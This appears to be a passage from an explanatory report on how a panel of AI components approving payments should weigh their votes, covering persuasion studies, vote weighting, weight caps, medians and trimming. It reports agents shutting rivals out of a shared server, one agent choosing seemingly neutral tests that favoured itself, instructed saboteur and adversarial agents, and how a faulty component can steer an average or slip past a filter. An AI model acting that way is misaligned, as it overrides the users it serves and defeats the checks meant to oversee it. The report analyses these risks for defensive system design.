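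There is better evidence that ability gives a model influence, since one stronger model beat two weaker ones in 62% of turns. But the size of the effect depends heavily on the models. In one-on-one debates, Qwen2.5-7B won 83% of turns against the 3B version, while the stronger model won only 57% to 63% in the other three pairings. The researchers note that the smallest models debated poorly. A modest lead in ability may therefore bring only a small gain in influence.

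The two studies are compatible if a majority influences a component more when it has to combine answers than when it has to judge arguments. If so, rewording the payment panel's instructions would be an easy way to reduce the majority's influence, although neither study tested different wordings for this purpose.

A majority can also win when one member has the decisive evidence. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four copies of a Claude model chose between two options, such as job candidates or properties. The facts all four knew favoured the worse option, while facts known only to individual members favoured the better one. Over 400 runs per model, groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models. A single copy with all the facts was right nearly every time.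 A payment panel could fail in the same way if only A had seen that the supplier's bank details had changed.

### Group size and shared preferences

A group can also settle on an answer that none of its members favoured at the start. Flint, Aiello and colleagues studied this in groups of identical copies of a model in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026). At each step, two randomly chosen members each picked one of two words at the same time. Both gained 100 points if their words matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each member remembered its last five encounters, and none was told to make the whole group agree.

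For four models and 11 pairs of words, the researchers extracted each model's probability of choosing a word after every possible history and used these probabilities to simulate groups of many sizes. Groups usually settled on one word, but often not the one suggested by a single copy's first choice. GPT-4o had no clear initial preference between "White" and "African", yet groups of three settled on "African" in 60% of runs, groups of ten in 72%, groups of 100 in 98% and groups of 1,000 in practically all. Llama 3.1 initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but this preference reversed in groups of six or more.

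A model makes its first choice with no history, but its later choices depend on what it remembers, so it can favour one word at first and lean towards the other once it has seen a mixture of both. A few chance matches early on often decide the outcome in a small group, but in a large group they average out and the models' shared tendency prevails. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

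This makes identical copies a poor safeguard against dominance. Limiting each copy's influence would not remove a tendency they all share, and adding copies can make its effect more certain. The game is very different from an invoice review, though, because it has no correct answer and the members do not argue. In a version where members gave short reasons, larger groups still developed stronger preferences, but further testing is needed to determine whether reversals also occur.

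### Dominance without persuasion

A model can also determine the outcome without persuading the other models. Anthropic gave three copies of a Claude model access to the same server and told each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. Only one could succeed, and the copies started with no information about one another. Anthropic ran the test 120 times per model, for up to four hours each time.

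Anthropic classified a run as settled by force if one agent shut the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all agreed on a resolution. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours. Some runs ended in passivity.

Despite the 98% figure, Mythos 5 sometimes used force. In some runs, one agent shut the others out before restoring their access and agreeing to a truce. A truce could also leave one agent in charge. In several runs, the agents agreed to a contest to see which language performed best. In Anthropic's example, the agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. It won, and the other two gave up the tasks their users had set them.

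The agents in this experiment were not trying to reach a joint decision, so it provides little evidence of how often a component would override a panel. But it does show a gap in any balance layer that limits only votes and messages. If A can send payments itself, it does not need to persuade or outvote B through E. The company would have to ensure that no component can release money or change another's access without the panel's approval.

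### Limits of the evidence

Most of the evidence on influence comes from multiple-choice questions, where adopting a peer's view means choosing the same option, which is easy to count. Components that write reports or use tools can influence each other in ways that are harder to detect, for example by deciding which documents the others read. Bause and colleagues name open-ended writing and tool use as subjects for future work.

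Another limitation is that some experiments assigned the models' roles. Ko and colleagues instructed the opposing peers to defend wrong answers, with invented sources if necessary, and Choi, Kim and colleagues told their debaters never to waver. These experiments show what effect a persistent opponent can have, but not how often a model becomes one without such instructions. Bause and colleagues' work is more informative about this, because their components varied in stubbornness even though all were free to change their positions.

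The groups were also small and their members similar. Bause and colleagues and Anthropic used copies of one model within each group, as did Flint and colleagues, whose groups were much larger. The payment panel's main risk comes from one component that is clearly stronger than the rest. Only two studies, one by Ko and colleagues and one by Choi, Kim and colleagues, varied the models' ability directly, and both used models that are weak by current standards.

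Newer models may be harder to mislead. In another of Anthropic's tests, a model had to choose routes using reports from four sources, one of which lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. However, Anthropic warns that simply making models more sceptical would help them resist a liar but make them less likely to listen to a lone member with decisive evidence.

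## When one component should be allowed to decide

A balance layer that stops A from settling invoices on its own blocks its correct decisions as well as its wrong ones. The argument against limiting dominance has four premises: the components differ in competence, the system can tell which are better, their errors are independent, and only accuracy matters. If all four are true, there is a mathematically best way to weight the votes, and sometimes it gives one component complete control.

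### The best weights for independent votes

Suppose each component votes to pay or to hold an invoice, and component i is right with probability pᵢ whichever answer is correct. If paying is right, the component votes to pay with probability pᵢ. If paying is wrong, it does so with probability 1 − pᵢ. Its vote to pay therefore multiplies the odds in favour of paying by pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ), and a vote to hold divides them by the same amount. With independent errors, the effects of several votes multiply, so their logarithms add up. The best weight for each component is

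wᵢ = log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)),

and the system should choose the side with the larger total. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, both studied this problem. The formula assumes that the two answers are equally likely before anyone votes. A component that is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one that does worse gets a negative weight, because its vote is evidence for the opposite answer.

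Suppose A is right 95% of the time and B, C, D and E are each right 70% of the time. With natural logarithms, A has a weight of 2.94 and the others have 0.85 each. Three of the others together have 2.54, but all four have 3.39, so the best rule is to follow A unless the other four all disagree with it. This is the same rule as in the yes-or-no vote where A had 40% of the weight.

The best rule is right 95.4% of the time, compared with 95.0% for A alone and 90.3% for an equal vote. Over a thousand invoices, the company would make about 46 mistakes with the best rule and 97 with the equal vote. The four weaker components add little because they can correct A only when all four agree.

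If A is right more than about 97% of the time, its vote is stronger evidence than the votes of the other four components, even when all four disagree with it. A should then decide alone, and the system could save money by not running the others. The table shows how often each rule is right for different levels of A's accuracy, with the other four still at 70%.

| A's competence | Equal vote | A unless the other four all disagree | A alone |
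|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 81.0% | 69.1% | 60.0% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 84.2% | 80.0% |
| 90% | 89.0% | 91.7% | 90.0% |
| 95% | 90.3% | 95.4% | 95.0% |
| 98% | 91.1% | 97.7% | 98.0% |

Equal voting works best until A's competence reaches about 84.5%, so a component can be clearly better than its peers and still not warrant extra power.

Shapley and Grofman give an example in which a small change in one member's competence greatly changes another's power. In a group of three with competences of 55%, 60% and 70%, the best member should decide alone. If the weakest improves from 55% to 65%, simple majority voting becomes the best rule. The strongest member's weight stays the same, because the formula uses only its own competence, but that member goes from deciding alone to having no more power than the others.

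Weak members can also help a group that already has strong ones. For five voters who are right 90%, 90%, 60%, 60% and 60% of the time, Shapley and Grofman calculate that one of the best members alone would be right 90.0% of the time and an equal vote 87.7%. The best rule reaches 92.7% by following the two strong members when they agree and letting the other three break the tie when the two disagree.

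Real components often make the same mistakes. Models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than their error rates would predict, according to earlier research that Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, cite. This doesn't always favour limits. If B to E are copies that always vote alike, their unanimous opposition is worth only one vote of 0.85, and A should decide alone even at 95%. (The section on hidden central control returns to correlated errors.)

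### How much the best component wins by in practice

Several recent experiments suggest that models differ enough for an equal vote to do worse than the best model alone. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) combined nine small language models on 1,560 questions, mostly multiple-choice. The best single model was right 75.0% of the time, compared with 63.0% for a majority vote among all nine. On questions where at least one model had the right answer but that answer was not the clear favourite, the majority vote was right 6.2% of the time.

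The gap is much smaller when the models are closer in ability. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical reasoning, a vote among twelve models scored 88.0% and the best single model 88.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. The vote cost 10.2 times as much. The best committee of four reached 89.4% at 3.1 times the price of the best model, but it was chosen with hindsight, and a real system would have to find it without knowing the answers. Whether the extra 1.1 points are worth the price depends on how serious an error would be.

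Whether one component should decide also depends on the type of task. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) found that mixed teams did no better than their strongest member on disjunctive tasks, which a group can solve if one member finds the answer. But on Fermi questions, which ask for rough numerical estimates, a team of five small models beat each of its members. Estimates that are too high can cancel those that are too low, but a wrong verdict on an invoice has no such offsetting effect. The payment panel might therefore let A decide whether an invoice is fraudulent but average all five components' estimates of what the work should have cost.

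Discussion does not reliably solve the problem either. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four models discuss a question for four rounds and then vote. In one task, the team ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon, and one member had the expert reasoning behind the correct ranking. The teams' rankings had 79% more error than the expert's when nobody knew who the expert was, and 82% more when the researchers identified the expert. The other members tended to propose compromises, such as moving an item halfway towards where the expert had put it. Teams that deferred more to the expert did better. Larger teams, up to eight members, fell further behind the expert.

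These ranking tasks used two weak models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 problems from each of five standard benchmarks. They conclude that the teams fell 6% to 41% short of their experts, but they define the expert as whichever model did best on each problem, which nobody would know in advance. Compared with the model that had the best overall score on each benchmark, teams that received no hint were at most two percentage points behind on four benchmarks and 10.5 points behind on the fifth, a set of mathematics problems. So the evidence that discussion holds back a strong model is good for the ranking tasks and much weaker for the benchmarks.

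When the researchers told the teams which member was best on each problem, the teams beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks, by 1.5 to 8 points. This supports giving influence to whichever component is best at the current question, although the researchers used the answer key to identify the best member.

### Whether the system knows which component is best

The weights in the payment example are right only if A's competence is 95%. Suppose it is 60%, because the company tested A on easy invoices or because suppliers have changed how they bill. The weighted rule, which still follows A unless the other four all disagree, is now right 69% of the time, while an equal vote would be right 81%. The company loses 12 percentage points of accuracy by relying on the wrong figure, compared with the 5 it gains when the figure is correct.

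Despite this asymmetry, an equal vote isn't always the safer choice. If the company thinks there is a 30% chance that A's competence is 60% and a 70% chance that it is 95%, following A and taking an equal vote do equally well on average. If it has less doubt about A than that, it should follow A. But a short record leaves a lot of doubt. If A was right on 19 of 20 past invoices, its measured competence is 95%, yet a component that is right only 84% of the time would do at least that well about 15% of the time. Choosing A because it had the best record of the five adds to the doubt, since the component with the best record is more likely than the others to have been lucky.

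Economists have found the same problem when combining forecasts. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, reports that a simple average often outperforms more complicated weighting schemes. Stock and Watson found in 2004 that the best schemes were often those that adapted their weights little or not at all to the data, according to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017). Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle because weights based on past accuracy should help.

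The usual explanation, from Smith and Wallis in 2009, is that estimating the weights adds error. Suppose two components estimate what a repair should cost. Their errors are independent and average zero, with variances of 1 and 1.5. The best weights are 0.6 and 0.4, which give the combined estimate an error variance of 0.600. Equal weights give 0.625, so the best weights reduce the variance by only 4%. If the company overestimates the better component and gives it a weight of 0.75, the variance rises to 0.656, which is worse than with equal weights.

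*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) cites research showing that estimated weights are often further from the best weights than equal weights are. It also names sudden changes in the underlying process as a likely cause of unstable weights. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) instead attributes the puzzle to how researchers compare forecasts. Random variation in the component forecasts can hide even large differences due to the weights, so the usual tests have trouble detecting an improvement. If this is right, the puzzle is weaker evidence against estimated weights than it seems, because some may have improved forecasts without the tests detecting it.

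In either case, the puzzle is most relevant to components of similar quality, for which the best weights are close to equal. The nine models that Rozza and colleagues combined evidently differed a lot, and weighting them helped. The researchers drew eight answers from each model, so a model that gave two different answers could add some support to both. Adding up this support with equal weights scored 71.4%. Weighting the models by the logarithmic formula raised the score to 76.9%, about two points above the best model alone.

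Their method also needed no answer key. It starts by guessing each model's reliability and uses these guesses to estimate how likely each answer is to be right. It then revises each model's reliability according to how much probability its answers received, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Weights from this method did about as well as weights from known answers. This seems to make the second premise much easier to satisfy, since a company rarely learns the truth about every invoice.

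However, a method that learns how reliable models are from how often they agree will presumably trust models that share the same mistakes. Rozza and colleagues found that their models did agree on wrong answers more often than independence predicts, though correcting for this slightly lowered accuracy. The system was also badly overconfident, with an average confidence of 99.1% in answers that were right 76.9% of the time. And when each model gave only one answer, using weights from the answer key gave a score of 73.0%, lower than the best model's score alone. This should not happen with independent errors and correct weights, so at least one of the formula's assumptions must have failed.

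Another way to set weights is to ask the models how confident they are. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) took 16 answers per question from one small model and gave the confident answers more weight, which beat a plain majority vote. The paper warns that this does not show that the model's stated confidence is accurate. It also compared answers from only one model, so it provides little evidence about whether a confident answer from one model is more reliable than a hesitant answer from another.

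Theory gives some support to letting the expert decide even when information is incomplete. *Expert rule versus majority rule under partial information* (1993) assumes that only the general distribution of expertise in a panel is known, and finds that following the expert is much more likely than majority voting to be the best rule, especially in large panels. But the rule that is more often best isn't necessarily more accurate on average, because the losses in the remaining cases may be larger.

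*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) gives the most practical advice, which is to compare the best single model with the combined answer on cases with known answers, and to use the single model if combining doesn't help. The company could do this with past invoices, as long as it used one set to choose A and another to make the comparison.

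### Choosing the best component for each question

Component A may not be the best one for every invoice. In Rozza and colleagues' experiment, one of the weakest models overall was the best at school mathematics, and most of the gain over the best single model came from those questions. A system could therefore let one component decide each question, with different components deciding different questions.

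Bause and colleagues derive the condition under which this beats an ensemble with fixed weights. They measure error as the squared distance between a view and the truth. For any set of weights,

error of the weighted average = weighted average of the components' errors − diversity,

where diversity is the weighted average of the squared distances between the components' views and the group's view. Averaging thus has a built-in advantage whenever the components disagree. Giving one component all the weight reduces diversity to zero, so it pays only if that component's error is lower than the average error by more than the diversity lost.

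A scored the original invoice 0.2, B and D scored it 0.6, and C and E scored it 0.7, for an average of 0.56. If the invoice is a fraud, the correct score is 0. The components' squared errors then average 0.348, and the diversity is 0.034, so the equal-weight average has a squared error of 0.314. A's squared error is 0.04. Routing the invoice to A therefore lowers the error by 0.308 from the components' average error, far more than the 0.034 of diversity it gives up. But if the invoice is genuine, the correct score is 1, and A's squared error is 0.64, compared with 0.194 for the equal-weight average.

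The system has to choose without knowing which case it is in. For invoices with these five scores, routing to A gives a lower expected error if more than 62% of those invoices should be held. The better choice therefore depends on how accurate A is on this kind of invoice, and A's overall record may be a poor guide to that.

A router can beat a fixed ensemble even if it often picks the wrong component. Bause and colleagues consider an ideal case in which each component is competent on its own share of the questions and gives every answer equal probability on the rest. With five components, two possible answers and a competent component that gives the right answer a probability of 0.95, their formula implies that routing beats the best fixed ensemble as long as the router picks the wrong component less than 67% of the time. The threshold is this high because a wrongly chosen component still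 gives the right answer a probability of 0.5. A component that is confident and wrong would give it a much lower probability. Bause and colleagues note that a fixed ensemble may do better if the router relies on confidence and the components are overconfident when wrong.

The researchers also compared accuracy in the discussions described in the previous section, where influence shifted from question to question without a separate router. On academic questions, discussion beat both a simple average of the initial views and a fixed ensemble in 11 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. On common-sense questions, it did so in only one of 12. Most of the differences were small, and the fixed ensemble had an advantage because the researchers fitted its weights to the same questions. Letting influence vary seems to help on some kinds of questions but not others, perhaps because confidence is a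 better guide to competence on academic material.

A cascade is a compromise between routing and following one component. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses one to catch false statements by language models. The strongest model decides unless its confidence falls below a threshold, when it passes the case to a second model, which can pass it to a third. The study sets the thresholds so that the strongest model always decides at least half of the cases. On the payment panel, A would decide alone when it was confident, so a cascade would not protect the company from A's confident mistakes.

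### When one member has the decisive facts

A component can deserve influence because it has information the others lack, even if it is no more capable than they are. Psychologists call this situation a hidden profile. In Anthropic's hidden-profile test (see the previous section), individual members held the decisive facts, and only groups of Claude Mythos 5 usually chose the right option.

Success requires a member to identify its private information as important and report it, and the others to give it more weight than an apparent consensus. Anthropic compares the failures to those of human groups, in which members either never mention the facts that only they know or don't press them once the others agree. Limiting how far one component can move the others could make the second failure more common. If only A has seen that a supplier's bank details changed the day before, the other four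 should all change their votes because of A, and A's influence share on that invoice should be close to 100%.

But the experiment doesn't support putting one member in charge, because each member had only some of the facts, and one who ignored the others would also have chosen badly. Since a single copy with all the facts was nearly always right, the main problem was probably getting the information to whoever decides. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) similarly found that when every agent already had the evidence, three methods of working together did no better than a majority vote that used the same amount of computation. Dividing the reading among the agents helped when the evidence was spread over more documents than any of them could read in full.

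It can also help to tell a group who knows what. In one of Pappu and colleagues' tasks, each of four members had hidden information about a different candidate in a student election. Teams had 66% more error than the expert baseline when members didn't know who held which information, and 17% more when they did, though the second figure is uncertain by about 18 points either way. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) cites evidence that explicitly ranking members by reliability can redirect influence. A payment panel could therefore label each claim with its source, such as by noting that only A had access to the bank's records, without changing the voting weights.

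### Manipulation, unfamiliar inputs and values

Even if the company has measured A's competence correctly, an attacker can make that measurement irrelevant. Suppose a fraudster learns to write invoices that always make A vote the wrong way but don't affect B to E. If A decides alone, every such invoice succeeds. The best rule for ordinary invoices stops the fraud only when B to E are all right, which happens 24% of the time. An equal vote stops it 65% of the time.

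If attacks are rare, following A can still be more accurate overall. With the competences in the example, the equal vote is more accurate once the fraudster controls A's vote on more than 11% of invoices. But accuracy gives every invoice the same weight, and a fraudster would probably target large ones. If the attacked invoices are ten times the size of the others and losses are proportional to size, the threshold falls to about 1.2%. For a company that expects determined attackers, this is a strong reason to limit A.

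Pappu and colleagues found some direct evidence that averaging protects a group from sabotage. They gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, and the teams' results hardly suffered. They suggest that the same averaging that wastes an expert's knowledge also dilutes a saboteur's influence. But no member of these teams had special expertise, so the saboteur had no reputation to exploit. If A were compromised, the other components might well defer to it because of its long record of being right.

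Unfamiliar inputs cause a similar problem without an attacker. A's record comes from past invoices, and A may do worse on those from a new supplier or under a new type of contract. An equal vote protects well against this only if the other components do not fail at the same time. If all five drop to 60% on the new invoices and their errors stay independent, the equal vote is right 68% of the time and the rule that favours A 64%. That gain of 4 or 5 points is much smaller than the 12 points the company would gain if only A had become unreliable. If all five learned from similar data and make the same mistakes, limiting A may not help at all.

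The premise that only accuracy matters also fails when one mistake costs more than another. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* links the best decision rule to the decision maker's preferences as well as to the advisers' competence. If nine in ten invoices are genuine, the system should add log 9, or about 2.20, to the side that favours paying. A would then need the support of two other components to hold an invoice. If wrongly paying costs nine times as much as wrongly holding, the system should add the same amount to the side that favours holding, and the two adjustments cancel out. Neither changes the components' weights, so unequal costs are a reason to move the threshold but not, by themselves, to limit A.

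Disagreements about values are a more serious problem, because there may be no correct answer to measure competence against. Suppose the company is short of cash and can pay either a small supplier that might otherwise go bankrupt or a large one that charges interest. A's skill at detecting fraud gives it no special authority here. Nitzan and Paroush explicitly assume that the members of a group have the same objectives and differ only in how well they can find the best way to achieve them. If the components weigh the suppliers' interests differently, this assumption is false and the logarithmic weights have no justification.

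Shapley and Grofman anticipate this objection and propose that, where no choice is correct in itself, the group could treat as correct whatever an infinitely large population would choose by majority vote. A component's competence would then be its ability to predict that choice. This might work for a system meant to represent public opinion, but someone still has to choose the population, and different populations may give different answers. The proposal also makes the majority right by definition, which many people would reject on questions about the treatment of minorities.

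Limiting A doesn't solve this problem either, since five models with equal votes have no better claim than one to decide whom the company should treat generously. The company's managers could set the priorities and leave the panel to answer factual questions, such as which supplier is likely to go bankrupt. Competence has a clear meaning again on those questions, and the case for giving A more weight depends on its record.

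## Weight caps, medians and trimming

A company that does not want component A to settle invoices alone can cap A's weight. It can also combine the components' answers with a median or trimmed average, which gives an answer far from the rest little effect, whichever component it comes from.

### How a cap works

Suppose the company has given A to E weights of 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.06 and 0.04, and wants no weight above 0.30. Cutting A to 0.30 frees 0.20, which has to go to the other four so that the weights still add up to one. This 0.20 is usually divided in proportion to their existing weights. The combined weight of B to E rises from 0.50 to 0.70, so each of their weights is multiplied by 1.4.

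This pushes B to 0.35, above the cap. The procedure cuts B to 0.30 as well, shares the excess 0.05 among C, D and E in proportion, and checks again. No weight is now above 0.30, so it stops.

| Step | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| After cutting A | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.084 | 0.056 |
| After cutting B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.096 | 0.064 |

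Because the weights must sum to one, the cap for n components cannot be lower than 1/n. Five weights capped at 0.15, for example, sum to at most 0.75. A cap of exactly 1/n, or 0.20 for five components, makes all the weights equal, so the weighted average becomes an ordinary average. A cap also sets a minimum number of components with nonzero weight. At a cap of 0.30, the minimum is four, because three weights sum to at most 0.90.

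Sharing the excess in proportion has a mathematical justification. Warmuth and Kuzmin (2008), in *Randomized Online PCA Algorithms with Regret Bounds*, use this procedure in an algorithm that learns how much to trust each of several experts. It produces the capped weights closest to the original ones, if the distance between new weights uᵢ and old weights wᵢ is the relative entropy

d(u, w) = u₁ log(u₁/w₁) + ... + uₙ log(uₙ/wₙ).

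To minimize the distance, the ratio uᵢ/wᵢ must be the same for every component below the cap, so all their weights grow by the same factor. In the example, this gives a distance of 0.089. If the company instead added 0.05 to each weight from B to E, the weights would be 0.30, 0.30, 0.20, 0.11 and 0.09, and the distance would be 0.099. That would also more than double the weight of E, the component with the least justification for an increase.

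Stock indices use the same procedure. The S&P 500 weights large American companies by market value, and a few of them now make up a large part of the total. According to Anguiano's *Introducing the S&P 500 3% Capped Index*, the capped version cuts any company above 3% back to 3% each quarter, shares the excess proportionally among the uncapped companies, and repeats until none exceeds the cap. Indexology Blog's *35/20 Vision* (2026) notes that weights in a related family of capped indices can exceed the cap between checks as share prices move. The same could happen on a payment panel that adjusts its weights after every invoice but checks the cap once a month. Warmuth and Kuzmin's algorithm avoids this by applying the cap after every update.

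Capping a component's weight does not cap its voting power. In a yes-or-no vote with the final weights in the table, any two of A, B and C form a majority, so D and E can never change the decision on an invoice. Under the original weights, each of them occasionally could.

### Why a capped average can still fail

Extreme scores still have extra influence on a capped average. With A's weight capped at 0.25, the company released the original payment, but if A had scored the invoice 0 instead of 0.2, the total would have been 0.49 and the company would have held the payment. A component that exaggerates its scores can therefore regain some of the influence that a cap removes.

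If scores must fall between 0 and 1, no component can move the total by more than its own weight. Without such limits, one component can move the average by any amount. Suppose the five components estimate how many hours a repair should have taken, and their answers are 10, 11, 12, 13 and 1,000. With equal weights of 0.20, the mean is 209 hours. A stricter weight cap couldn't help, because 0.20 is the lowest cap possible with five components.

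Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved a general version of this. Their subject was the training of one model on many computers, each of which proposes a change to the model's parameters. They called a computer Byzantine if it might do anything at all, including sending false values or colluding with others. The proof is one line long. Suppose the rule multiplies each input Vᵢ by a fixed weight λᵢ other than zero and adds up the results. If the last component wants the outcome to be U, it only has to send

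Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − ... − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ.

The weighted sum then equals U exactly. In the repair example, a component could produce an outcome of 500 hours by reporting 2,454. A smaller weight only means that the false number has to be larger. Under the capped weights in the table, E has a weight of 0.064 and would have to report about 7,650, but nothing stops it from doing so. Setting the weight to zero would work, but the company would first have to know which component was at fault.

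The exact formula requires the bad component to have access to what the others have sent, and Blanchard and colleagues assume it does. Without that access, it could not hit 500 exactly, but it could still ruin the estimate. An accidental error, such as a misplaced decimal point, would do the same.

The company can reject or clip any estimate outside a plausible range, such as 0 to 100 hours. Clipping at 100 lowers the mean from 209 to 29, but that is still more than twice what any of the other four components estimated. The company also has to know the plausible range in advance.

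### Medians and trimmed means

The median is the middle value of the sorted inputs, or the average of the two middle values if there is an even number of inputs. For the five repair estimates it is 12, and it would still be 12 if the largest estimate were a million. A trimmed mean drops the k highest and k lowest values and averages the rest. With k = 1, it drops 10 and 1,000 and averages 11, 12 and 13, which also gives 12. With k = 2, only the middle of the five values is left, so the trimmed mean equals the median.

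Statisticians compare such rules by their breakdown point, which *Multidimensional trimming based on projection depth* describes as, roughly, the smallest fraction of bad inputs that can make the result useless. For an estimate like this one, "useless" means that the bad inputs can move it arbitrarily far. With n inputs, the breakdown point is 1/n for the mean and (k + 1)/n for a trimmed mean that drops k values at each end. Some authors, including Loh (2023) in *Robust statistics*, instead use the largest fraction that a rule can withstand, which makes the mean's breakdown point zero. The same median of five values has a breakdown point of 60% under the first definition and 40% under the second.

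The table compares the three rules for five inputs. The last column assumes that all components are honest and that their errors are independent, equally large and normally distributed.

| Rule | 10, 11, 12, 13, 1,000 | 10, 11, 12, 1,000, 1,000 | Bad inputs tolerated | Error variance with no bad inputs (mean = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 209 | 407 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Trimmed mean, k = 1 | 12 | 341 | 1 | 1.14 |
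| Median | 12 | 12 | 2 | 1.43 |

The median tolerates the most bad inputs, but under these assumptions its error variance is 43% higher than the mean's when no input is bad. The variance of a trimmed mean that drops one value at each end is only 14% higher. A company that expects at most one faulty component at a time would probably do better with the trimmed mean.

If fewer than half of the inputs are bad, the median always lies within the range of the honest values. For example, if two of five inputs are bad and both are too high, the median is the highest honest value. With three bad inputs, the median can itself be bad. Loh notes that no rule can do better if adding the same amount to every input must add that amount to the result. Without that condition, a rule can be unbreakable, but not in a useful way. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) gives the example of a constant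 estimator, which here would answer "12 hours" for every repair.

A median also removes the incentive to exaggerate. The five scores on the original invoice were 0.2, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7. Their median is 0.6, and it stays at 0.6 if A lowers its score to 0. Comparing the median with the threshold of 0.5 is the same as taking a majority vote on whether the score is above 0.5, so A has one vote however extreme its score is.

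The company can combine weights and a median by using a weighted median. This method sorts the estimates from lowest to highest, adds up their weights in that order, and picks the estimate at which the sum reaches half of the total. If A to E give the five repair estimates in order from 10 to 1,000, the weighted median with the final capped weights is 11. The cap still matters, because a component with more than half the weight would determine every weighted median. The number of bad components that the rule can tolerate depends on their weights. It can tolerate the failure of C, D and E together, which hold 0.40 of the weight, but not of A and B, which hold 0.60.

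### Trimming in a group of language models

In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) tested whether trimming helps language models agree. Fifteen honest agents, all running Llama-3.2-3B, each started with a random value. In each round, every agent saw the previous round's proposals and made a new one. The goal was for all fifteen to end on the same whole number, which could be any number between 0 and 50.

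The researchers added adversarial agents running on the same model. They told some to push the values up and others to push them down, to split the honest agents. Agents had no memory beyond the previous round and did not know which of the others were adversaries.

The filter was a short piece of ordinary code outside the models. It sorted the proposals an honest agent was about to receive, removed the f highest and the f lowest, and passed on the rest. In the main tests, f equalled the true number of adversaries. The filter limited what the honest agents read, but they still chose their next value freely.

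In 30 trials for each number of adversaries, the filtered groups agreed nearly every time. Without the filter, groups agreed less and less often as the number of adversaries grew. Smaller tests of ten trials each varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

| Temperature | 2 adversaries, no filter | 2 adversaries, filter | 4 adversaries, no filter | 4 adversaries, filter |
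|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

The unfiltered groups sometimes failed even with no adversaries, which the section on quorums discusses. More time did not help the groups facing six adversaries, which never agreed in 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

The filtered groups also continued to agree with more adversaries than theory guarantees they can handle. Exact agreement is possible against every kind of adversary only if the total number of agents is at least 3B + 1, where B is the number of adversaries. With fifteen honest agents, the limit is seven adversaries. Anand and Pappas explain that this limit concerns the worst possible adversary, and theirs was far weaker. It pushed towards the ends of the range, where the filter removes values, and it had no information about the filter. They warn that an adversary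 proposing values inside the honest range could evade the filter.

A designer rarely knows how many components are bad, so Anand and Pappas also tested a trim that was too large. They removed six values from each end when there were zero, two or four adversaries. All the filtered groups agreed, compared with 60%, 30% and 20% of the unfiltered ones. With no adversaries, this trim discards twelve honest proposals and leaves each agent with two or three from the middle. The remaining proposals were close together and nearly the same for every agent, which presumably made agreement easy.

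That result would probably not carry over to invoices. The game has no correct answer, so discarding honest proposals does no harm. On a payment panel, the discarded estimates contain information, and the company wants the group to be right as well as to agree.

The evidence is also thin. A model with three billion parameters is tiny by current standards, and a stronger one might agree more often unaided. Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 72%. With two adversaries, the unfiltered figures ranged from 10% to 70% across batches that seem to have differed only in the number of rounds, which shows how much the results varied by chance. The gap between filtered and unfiltered groups is too large and consistent to be chance, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

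In the main tests, every agent received values from every other agent. Anand and Pappas also tried a network in which agents received values from only some of the others, and each honest agent trimmed the values it received. Groups that didn't use trimming already agreed most of the time with up to four adversaries, so trimming added little.

### What trimming discards and what it misses

Trimming removes extreme scores even when they are correct, so it treats a component that alone has the decisive facts the same as a faulty one. On the original invoice, dropping the highest and lowest scores removes A's 0.2 and one of the 0.7s, which raises the average from 0.56 to 0.63. If the invoice is a fraud that only A detected, trimming has made the system more confident in the wrong decision. The company could reduce this risk by having the system report the scores it dropped, so that a person can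 review a large payment when the strongest component gives it a very low score.

The opposite failure is distortion that stays within the normal range. If four honest components estimate 10, 11, 12 and 13 hours, the fifth can put the median anywhere from 11 to 12 without giving an unusual answer. An hour on one repair hardly matters, but a component that always skews the estimate in the same direction could cost the company a lot over a thousand invoices.

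No aggregation rule can remove this error entirely. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) divides the squared distance between a rule's result and the average of the honest inputs by the variance of the honest inputs, and measures the rule by the worst case of this ratio. If f of n inputs may be bad, the worst case is at least f/(n − 2f) for every rule.

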